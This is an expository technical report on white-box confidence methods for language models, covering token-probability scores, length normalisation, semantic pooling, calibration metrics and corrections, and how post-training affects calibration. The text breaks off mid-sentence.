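# White-box confidence methods for language models: token weighting and conformal prediction

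## What a language model's probabilities are and what a confidence score must do

White-box confidence methods estimate how trustworthy a large language model's answer is from numbers the model computes while writing it. The most important are the probabilities of the words, or pieces of words, in the answer. Language models often produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. A usable confidence estimate lets a system withhold such an answer, pass it to a person or ask the user for a clearer question. One family of techniques, token weighting, changes how much each word or piece of a word counts towards the confidence score. Another, conformal prediction, uses questions with known answers to turn a score into a set of answers, or a refusal to answer, with a chosen error rate.

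### From tokens to the probability of a text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens: whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which form the next-token distribution. A decoding rule then picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

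Because every distribution depends on the prompt $x$ and on the tokens already written, the chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole text $y$ of $T$ tokens as a product, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model writes "The capital is Canberra" with token probabilities 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80. Ignoring the end-of-text token, the sequence probability is 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.342.

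In practice, software works with log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of these numbers, because a sum of logarithms is easier to handle than a product of small fractions. Here the logarithms are −0.693, −0.105, −0.051 and −0.223, which add up to −1.073, and $e^{-1.073}$ is again 0.342. Logarithms become necessary for longer texts because the product gets very small. For example, 200 tokens at 0.9 each have a sequence probability of about 7 in 10 billion, or a log-probability of −21.1.

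Greedy decoding does not always find the most likely text. If the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, greedy decoding picks A. But if the most likely continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B, the text that starts with B is more likely overall, with probability 0.36 compared to 0.24.

### A likely wording and a true answer

The sequence probability estimates how likely this exact wording is to follow this prompt, not how likely the answer is to be right. A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs gives each label a probability, which serves as its confidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, present the sequence probability as the counterpart for generated text. But a classifier's labels are mutually exclusive, while different texts can state the same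 answer, as in Liang and colleagues' example of "10 cents" and "\$0.10".

In the Australian example, suppose the model also gives probability 0.40 to the one-word answer "Canberra". The two wordings then have a combined probability of 0.74, though neither has more than 0.40. The difference is larger for a prompt with many correct answers, such as "Name a prime number below 100". There are 25 such primes, so a model that spread its probability evenly over them would give each answer only 0.04 and never be wrong. Length can also lower an answer's probability, because each extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1. Length normalisation, a kind of averaging over tokens, removes that automatic penalty.

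A high probability can mislead as well. The chain rule has no term for factual accuracy, so a model that has absorbed a common misconception from its training text may repeat it with a probability near 1. Liang and colleagues illustrate both failures with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Its sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed with one another but were wrong, while its token probabilities on an opinion question were spread over many phrasings of a single stance. These two hand-picked cases show that the failures occur, but not how often.

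Uncertainty usually means the spread of a model's possible outputs for a question, while confidence applies to one particular answer. Liu and colleagues write uncertainty as $U(x)$ and confidence as $C(x, s)$, where $s$ is the generated answer, and note that many papers use the words interchangeably. The prime-number prompt has high uncertainty in this sense, although every answer to it deserves high confidence.

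### Ranking, calibration and coverage

A confidence score does not have to be a probability. Researchers evaluate it by collecting answers, marking each one right or wrong, and comparing the marks with the scores. They can mark answers using a human judge, a second language model, or a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Liu and colleagues warn that this choice strongly affects an experiment's conclusions, especially for free-form text, and Liang and colleagues observe that papers report results side by side even where their definitions of a right answer differ. Two published figures for the same method may therefore differ because of the marking alone.

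Ranking is a confidence score's ability to place right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting one half. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If a team has the staff to check 100 of every 1,000 answers, ranking is all it needs to pick the 100 least trustworthy.

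Calibration is agreement between the score and the share of answers that are right. A perfectly calibrated score satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s \mid x) \mid C(x,s) = c] = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

where $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In words, of all the answers with a score of 0.8, 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. It sorts $n$ answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

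$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

If ten answers have a score of 0.9 and seven are right, and another ten have a score of 0.6 and six are right, the gaps between score and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, and ECE is 0.1. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between each answer's score and its mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so 0 is best. For these 20 answers it is 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 for a constant score of 0.5. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also penalises scores that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

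A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers six questions, and its three right answers score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 while its three wrong answers score 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But the average score is 0.95 and only half the answers are right. With bins of width 0.1, all six answers fall into the top bin, so ECE is the difference, 0.45. Someone who acted on every answer scoring above 0.9 would expect about one error in twenty but be wrong half the time.

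| Score given to the six answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 (right); 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 (wrong) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Stretched, $10 \times (\text{score} - 0.90)$: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7; 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Constant: 0.5 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Stretching the score with an increasing function keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays at 1 while calibration improves. The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors. A paper that reports only AUROC therefore leaves its method's calibration unknown, and ECE alone doesn't show whether a score can distinguish correct answers from errors.

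When a system returns a set of candidate answers for each question, coverage is the share of questions whose set contains a right answer. Suppose a system answers five multiple-choice questions with the sets {A}, {A, C}, {B}, {B, D} and {A, C, D}, and the right answers are A, C, D, B and A. Only the third set lacks the right answer, so coverage is 4/5, or 80%. Conformal prediction chooses a score threshold so that coverage reaches a target chosen in advance, provided that future questions resemble the ones used to choose the threshold.

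High coverage requires no knowledge. A program that ignores the question and includes each of four options with probability 0.8 also reaches 80% coverage in the long run, with an average of 3.2 options per set. A good score makes the sets smaller at the same coverage. Perfect ranking does not guarantee high coverage. In the table's example, a system that returned its one answer to each question would cover half of the questions, and reordering the scores could not add a right answer that the model never produced.

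### What a method can read

When only the text is available, a method can ask the same question several times and compare the answers, or ask the model to rate its own answer. Log-probabilities of the chosen tokens add one number per token, which is enough to calculate the probability of the whole answer with the chain rule. According to CVS Health's software documentation page *White-Box Scorers*, a score based on a single answer needs no further calls to the model.

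Some interfaces also list the most likely alternatives at each position. A list of the top 20 is enough to approximate the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, but calculating it exactly requires the full distribution. Entropy is low when one token holds nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. If the top 20 probabilities add up to 0.97, the other 0.03 may be spread over a few dozen tokens or many thousands, and the entropy differs between these cases.

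Deeper access lets a method use the model's hidden states and attention weights. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes text in layers, and a hidden state is the vector it holds for a token after a given layer. Attention weights record how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the present one. The intuition for using both, according to Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, is that the hidden states of true and hallucinated answers tend to lie in different regions and that their attention patterns also differ.

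Liang and colleagues rank the points where a model can be observed by how much information they carry. The hidden state is the sum of the updates from the parts of each layer, the last hidden state determines the token distribution, and grouping texts by meaning turns token probabilities into a distribution over meanings. Each step can discard information, so a method that uses only token probabilities may miss a sign of error that is visible in the hidden states.

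Authors disagree on what to call these levels. Kang and colleagues reserve "white-box" for methods that use hidden states, attention weights or the model's parameters, and they call access to token probabilities "gray-box". By their definition, TokenSAR and MARS, two methods that weight token probabilities by importance, are gray-box, while CSL, which takes its weights from attention, is white-box. Liu and colleagues and CVS Health also apply "white-box" to token-probability methods, and this report uses that broader definition. Kang and colleagues' distinction still matters in practice, because a provider can send log-probabilities over the internet, whereas attention weights and hidden states generally require users to run the model on their own machines.

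### Which commercial models return log-probabilities

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a setting in the company's interface that returns the log-probability of each output token. The interface can also return log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, according to *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library. Whether a model accepts the setting now depends on reasoning, the working that many models write before they answer.

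According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from any GPT-6 request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" level, so requests to them can never include these settings; OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for Astra. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have that level, so the restriction does not apply to them when reasoning is off. The changelog entry of 17 November for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol does not mention log-probabilities. The restriction predates GPT-6. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series, according to which log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

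Google has also moved away from providing log-probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* presented them as a feature of Google's Vertex AI platform, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example, and Google Cloud's reference pages still list the settings. LangChain, which makes software for building on language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 alternatives per token for Gemini. But when J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the values were missing, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that this is intended and that they are "no longer returned for 3.X models".

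Users had already built on the feature by then. One user reports in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to the Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro previews had worked before they began to fail. Reports on Gemini 2.5 conflict. J_Kvt found that 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities, but a participant in the other thread saw them stop on 2.5 too. The forum reply does not cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) made generally available on 13 October.

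Teams that buy access to a model therefore often have to choose between reasoning and log-probabilities. Some OpenAI models return log-probabilities when reasoning is switched off, but these are for the answer the model writes without reasoning, which may differ from the one it would have reached with reasoning. A team could also run a second, open model over the finished text and read that model's token probabilities, but these measure how likely the wording is under the second model rather than the one that wrote it. Teams that run an open-weight model themselves avoid both compromises because they can read every value from the logits to the hidden states.

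## Combining token probabilities into one score and calibrating it

An answer of 40 tokens comes with 40 token probabilities, but a system that must accept or withhold the answer needs a single number. The simplest scores use a fixed formula that treats every token alike.

| Score | Formula for $T$ tokens | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | Length |
| Length-normalised probability (geometric mean) | $\left(\prod_t p_t\right)^{1/T}$ | Very unlikely tokens, though less so in long texts |
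| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$ | The general level of the probabilities |
| Minimum | $\min_t p_t$ | The single least likely token |
| Mean token entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$ | The spread over all candidate tokens, written or not |

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the token written at position $t$, and $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at that position. Entropy is low when confidence is high. Many papers use perplexity, which is 1 divided by the length-normalised probability, so it ranks answers in reverse order.

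One doubtful token affects the formulas very differently. If ten tokens each have probability 0.90, the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean and the minimum are all 0.90. If one of the ten falls to 0.01, the arithmetic mean drops only to 0.81, while the geometric mean drops to 0.57 and the minimum to 0.01. The sequence probability falls from 0.35 to 0.004. The minimum reveals a single bad word that an average would dilute, but a harmless unusual word also lowers it, and a long text is more likely to contain one.

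Mean token entropy also depends on tokens the model did not write. Suppose the written token has probability 0.40. If one other token has the remaining 0.60, the entropy is 0.67, but if 60 other tokens have 0.01 each, it is 3.13. The other four scores are the same in both cases. However, entropy does not depend on which token the model writes. If two tokens have probabilities 0.90 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.33 whichever one is written. That may be why Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, found that the probabilities of the written tokens were better than entropy at detecting errors.

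### Length normalisation

Papers on language models usually credit length normalisation to Malinin and Gales, who built it into measures of uncertainty for whole sequences. *MARS* (2024), for example, takes its formula from them. Malinin and Gales say that earlier work had already used length normalisation, though inconsistently.

The length-normalised value lies between 0 and 1, but *MARS* points out that it does not come from a probability distribution. For example, the values for the earlier answers "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are 0.40 and 0.76, which already add up to more than 1.

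Dividing a score by output length does not remove the effect of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) plotted several scores against output length for Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and school mathematics. Longer outputs looked less certain when scored by sequence probability, but more certain when scored by perplexity or mean token entropy, which are divided by length. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so both trends were spurious on that task.

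Dilution can cause such a reversal. A text with one token at probability 0.40 and three at 0.95 has a length-normalised probability of 0.77. With 39 tokens at 0.95 instead of three, this rises to 0.93. If the 0.40 token is a wrong name, both texts are equally wrong.

Vashurin and colleagues correct for this by fitting a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the length, then subtracting the prediction. If the line predicts 12 for a 40-token translation and the actual score is 9, the corrected score is −3, which means the model was more certain than usual for that length. But length can reflect real differences in quality. In school mathematics, for example, longer solutions were more often wrong. For mathematics and summarisation, the correction therefore also includes a line relating quality to length, which requires reference answers to fit. The correction improved ranking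 even for scores that already divide by length.

### A wrong answer with the higher score

Length is not the only problem. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital twice, in four tokens each time:

- "The capital is Sydney", with token probabilities 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.40
- "Officially that is Canberra", with token probabilities 0.10, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.90

| Score | Sydney (wrong) | Canberra (right) |
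|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The wrong answer scores higher under all four formulas. The model gave Sydney a probability of only 0.40 and Canberra 0.90, but the right answer opens with a word that rarely starts a reply. Each score reflects both wording and meaning, and here the unusual opening word lowers the right answer's score by more than the city name raises it. Length normalisation doesn't change the ranking because the two answers are equally long.

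One remedy is token weighting, which would give the place names more influence than the words around them. Another is to pool the probability of all wordings with the same meaning. If $c$ is a meaning, its probability is the sum over the texts that express it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)$$

Suppose that after "The capital is" the model gave Canberra a probability of 0.55 and Sydney 0.40. The sequence "The capital is Canberra" then has a probability of 0.46. Adding the 0.05 from the "Officially" wording brings Canberra's total to 0.51, compared with 0.34 for Sydney. The pooled scores rank the right answer first without any change to the model.

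### Pooling over sampled answers

No one can list every possible wording, so methods approximate the sum. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts by sampling several answers to the same question. A second model then groups the answers that mean the same thing. It is usually a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. The score is the entropy over the groups:

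$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose a system samples ten answers, all worded differently. Six mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. If each answer counts equally, the entropy over wordings is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, but the entropy over meanings is only 0.90. The white-box version weights each answer by its probability. According to *MARS*, Kuhn and colleagues used length-normalised probabilities. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) reports that they tested the method with OPT models on TriviaQA and CoQA, where it outperformed the baselines.

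Sampling several answers to a question multiplies the computation, and many of the answers can be duplicates. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from the base version of Gemma 3 4B, and 30–50% of the short answers were duplicates. They replaced random sampling with beam search, a decoding method that keeps the most likely partial texts at each step and so produces distinct candidates, and weighted each candidate in proportion to its probability.

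Fadeeva and colleagues prove that ten beam-search candidates estimate a measure of disagreement between answers with less error than ten random samples do, whenever the candidates hold more than about 84% of the model's probability. Only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions met that condition, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Beam search still gave better results than random sampling across six question-answering datasets.

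Drawing more samples does not help when a model repeats the same mistake. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, list this among the weaknesses of sampling methods and also note that these methods do not estimate the uncertainty of a particular response. Semantic entropy is calculated for each question, so a right and a wrong answer drawn from the same ten samples have the same score.

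### Pooling over alternative tokens

Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP), a method from 2024, avoids repeated sampling by pooling alternative tokens at each position of a single answer. It uses an NLI model to find which of the likely alternatives to the written token keep the meaning and which contradict it. The token's score is the total probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning, divided by the combined probability of both groups. The score excludes alternatives that would start a different kind of claim.

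Suppose a model has written "She was born in" and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "1901", 0.2 to "1902" and 0.3 to "Vienna". The token "1901" then scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71. The calculation leaves out "Vienna" because a birthplace does not contradict a year. Toney-Wails and Wails report that CCP's results were comparable to fact-checking with external knowledge when judged against human annotation in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. CCP requires running the NLI model on many alternatives.

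Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, removed the second model. Their method groups the vocabulary once, in advance, using the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. While the model writes, two kinds of token count together with the written one:

- tokens in the same embedding cluster, such as "TV" and "television"
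- tokens that match the beginning of the text that follows, such as "tele" when the answer continues with "television"

If "television" has probability 0.45, "TV" 0.35 and "tele" 0.10, the pooled probability for that position is 0.90. The answer's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of the pooled probabilities across positions.

Cao and colleagues tested six open models on three question sets. Pooling raised AUROC over the plain sequence probability in all 18 combinations of model and question set, by 0.011 to 0.057. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, AUROC rose from 0.770 to 0.827. Most of the gain on Natural Questions came from the embedding clusters. Removing them lowered AUROC by up to 0.050, while removing the prefix matching lowered it by at most 0.006. The method's accuracy was competitive with CCP's, and it added on average 98% less computing time per answer than CCP did.

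This pooling suits short factual answers whose wordings differ by a near-synonym. It would help little with the Canberra example, because "The" and "Officially" are not synonyms and the two sentences differ in structure. The clusters also don't take context into account, so a word with two meanings may be put in the wrong cluster. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not calibrated and suggest adding calibration as a separate step.

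### Which tokens to count: evidence from mathematics

Whichever formula is used, when a model writes out its working first, the score can cover the whole text or only the final answer. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, using mathematics problems, where a final number is easy to check. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,319 school word problems from GSM8K, 300 from SVAMP and 400 harder problems from GSMHard.

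For each text they calculated the arithmetic mean and the length-normalised probability, once over all tokens and once over the final-answer tokens alone. They also tested two methods that need extra computation. The first, p(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$p(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{"True"})}{P(\text{"True"}) + P(\text{"False"})}$$

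The second, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the finished text through the model several times while randomly switching off parts of the network. If the answer depends on fragile internal computation, the distributions for the answer tokens will differ from run to run. The disagreement is the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. Suppose one run gives 0.9 to "7" and 0.1 to "8", and a second run gives the reverse. The averaged distribution has entropy 0.69 and each individual distribution has entropy 0.33, so the disagreement is 0.37 and the confidence is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. If both runs had given 0.9 to "7" and 0.1 to "8", the disagreement would be 0 and the confidence 1.

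The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE, where 0 is best) reported by Ma and colleagues. The "answer" columns use the arithmetic mean of the answer tokens' probabilities, before and after the isotonic regression described below. Before calibration, the length-normalised score for the same tokens has an ECE that differs by at most 0.007.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Full text, arithmetic | Full text, geometric | Answer only | p(True) | Dropout | Answer only, calibrated |
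|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.149 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.218 | 0.055 | 0.108 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.725 | 0.251 | 0.078 | 0.027 |
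| Llama-3.2-3B, SVAMP | 0.820 | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.097 | 0.036 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.304 | 0.315 | 0.168 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.637 | 0.634 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, SVAMP | 0.728 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.244 | 0.241 | 0.174 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
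| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.938 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.298 | 0.285 | 0.188 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SVAMP | 0.943 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.035 |

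The arithmetic mean over the full text had a lower ECE than either answer-only score in all 15 cases. This is because once a model has written out its working, it gives the final number a probability close to 1, whether or not the working is sound. For the two Qwen models, the answer-only ECE matches the share of wrong answers to within 0.001, as it would if every score were 1.00. The low ECE on the easy datasets therefore reflects the models' accuracy rather than an ability to spot mistakes.

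Token probabilities in the working do carry information about whether a solution is correct. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of these probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The averages for correct and incorrect solutions started out similar, then diverged as small differences at individual tokens accumulated.

Over the full text, the length-normalised probability had a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean in 11 of the 15 cases, including all five on GSMHard. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its greater sensitivity to occasional unlikely steps. It also helps that the length-normalised probability is a geometric mean, which can never exceed the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so it lowers an overconfident model's scores even if it doesn't lower those of wrong answers more than those of correct ones. In all four exceptions, the model answered more than 80% of the problems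 correctly, so there was less overconfidence to remove.

Neither full-text score was well calibrated on GSMHard. Excluding calibration with labelled answers, dropout had the lowest ECE there for all five models. However, it required about five extra passes and a carefully chosen dropout rate. In the tuning runs for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increased ECE from 0.159 to 0.510. Dropout also needed labelled data, because Ma and colleagues chose each rate using 100 labelled problems.

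The standard form of p(True) makes the model process the question and answer again. Ma and colleagues also tried asking the p(True) question directly after the original answer, to reuse the earlier computation. This cut the number of processed tokens by 88% on average and matched or improved ECE in 10 of the 15 cases. On GSMHard, however, ECE rose from 0.333 to 0.465 for one Llama model and from 0.251 to 0.481 for the other.

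DeepSeek had learned to mark its final answers in a different format from the one the test required, and Ma and colleagues believe this explains most of its unusually low accuracy. Some of its "wrong" answers may therefore be extraction failures, so its figures should be treated with some caution.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

If a score is consistently too high, a correction learned from labelled examples can lower it. The developer collects answers, marks them right or wrong, and fits a function that turns the raw score into an estimated chance that the answer is right.

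Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a z + b)}}$$

Here $z$ is the raw score on the log-odds scale, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$ for a score $s$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.62 and a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.79. Temperature scaling is a related method with one parameter, $t$, which divides all the logits before the softmax. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability from 0.665 to 0.506. Ma and colleagues used temperature scaling for the answer tokens and the two-parameter method for p(True). Their fitted temperatures ranged from 1.67 to 4.48, all above 1, which indicates overconfidence.

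Isotonic regression assumes only that an answer with a higher score is at least as likely to be right as one with a lower score. Suppose five answers have scores 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and their marks are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third marks are out of order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average. The fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and a new answer scoring 0.88 gets 0.5. This step function can follow shapes that an S-curve cannot, but five examples are too few to justify a confidence of exactly 0 or 1.

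Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of the answer-only arithmetic mean by 38–96%, and temperature scaling reduced it by 20–85%. Isotonic regression had the lower error in all 15 cases. It helped less when the score was already good, and for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K it raised the ECE of p(True) from 0.055 to 0.076.

These results used between 700 and 7,473 labelled problems, but Ma and colleagues found that about 50 were enough for a large improvement for Llama-3.1-8B on all three datasets. GSMHard needed the fewest. Calibration methods use confident errors to correct overconfidence, and such errors are rare when a model does well. At the accuracies in the table, 50 random problems would contain about 9 errors on GSM8K and about 32 on GSMHard. A team with few labels might therefore include more failures, but would then have to correct for oversampling them.

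Some of the calibrated scores were no more useful than a constant. After isotonic regression, the answer-only score of Qwen3-4B on GSM8K had an ECE of 0.019 and a Brier score of 0.059, compared with a Brier score of 0.058 for a constant equal to the model's accuracy, 0.938. On GSMHard, the calibrated score had a Brier score of 0.217, slightly worse than the 0.210 of a constant. Both correction methods depend on the order of the scores they receive, so if right and wrong answers all score about 1.00, the best correction is to report the average accuracy.

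A correction may also fail on another dataset or model. Ma and colleagues fitted corrections on one combination and applied them unchanged to another:

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE before | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 |
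| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 |

Here, Llama refers to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen to Qwen3-4B. A correction learned on easy problems didn't lower the scores on hard problems enough. One learned on hard problems lowered the scores on easy problems far too much, because it was fitted to data with frequent errors. The most extreme failure came from temperature scaling. When the temperature fitted to Qwen on GSM8K was applied to Llama on the same dataset, Llama's ECE rose to 0.824. This equals Llama's accuracy, so the corrected confidence must have been close to 0 for nearly every answer.

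### What post-training does to the probabilities

The overconfidence comes from post-training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. In post-training, developers train it to follow instructions, using example answers, human preferences or automatic checks of its output.

The best-known early evidence comes from a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report. Later papers cite both as showing that base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training damages this calibration. The answer to such a question is a single token, so there is no need to account for different wordings of the same answer.

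Newer open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Average ECE was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the tuned ones. It rose to 0.220 when the tuned models received the questions in their usual chat format. Accuracy improved by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and by another 1.1 with the chat format.

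Calibration worsened by very different amounts across models. For Llama 3.1 70B, ECE rose from 0.057 in the base model to 0.109 in the tuned model in chat format. For Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 0.062 to 0.421. These values are calculated from the probabilities of all four options, not only the chosen one, so they are not directly comparable with those from the mathematics study.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that p(True) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher, and ECE 0.098 higher, when the chat record showed an answer as the model's own than when it showed the same answer as the user's. They therefore suggest presenting the model's answer as though the user had supplied it. The higher p(True) for a model's own answers might help explain why asking for a verdict directly after the original answer worked poorly for the Llama models on GSMHard, but it cannot be the only cause,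 because the same method improved calibration for DeepSeek.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pooled probabilities are calibrated for free-form answers. The study sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Across more than 650 experiments on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, regardless of size. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and most of these were overconfident.

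Their explanation starts from the training objective. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%. Lowering the probability of its favoured answers on those questions would reduce its prediction error on the training text. If the model can easily recognise such questions, training should already have made that adjustment. The argument holds only if the model can estimate, before writing the first word, which meanings its answer is likely to have, and if the loss rewards accurate probabilities, as next-token prediction does.

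Post-training on example answers keeps that kind of loss, while reinforcement learning and preference training do not. In one family of models built on Mistral-7B, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the version tuned only on examples stayed better calibrated than the version that also had preference training. Step-by-step reasoning breaks the other requirement, because a model often cannot predict its final answer before it reasons. Base models that reasoned this way on mathematics were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples disagreed with it.

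Reasoning models usually go through a further training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check marks each final answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) followed Qwen3-8B through this stage. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the model's accuracy improved, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

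Ma, Wen and colleagues trace this to the reward, which is the total probability of producing a correct text:

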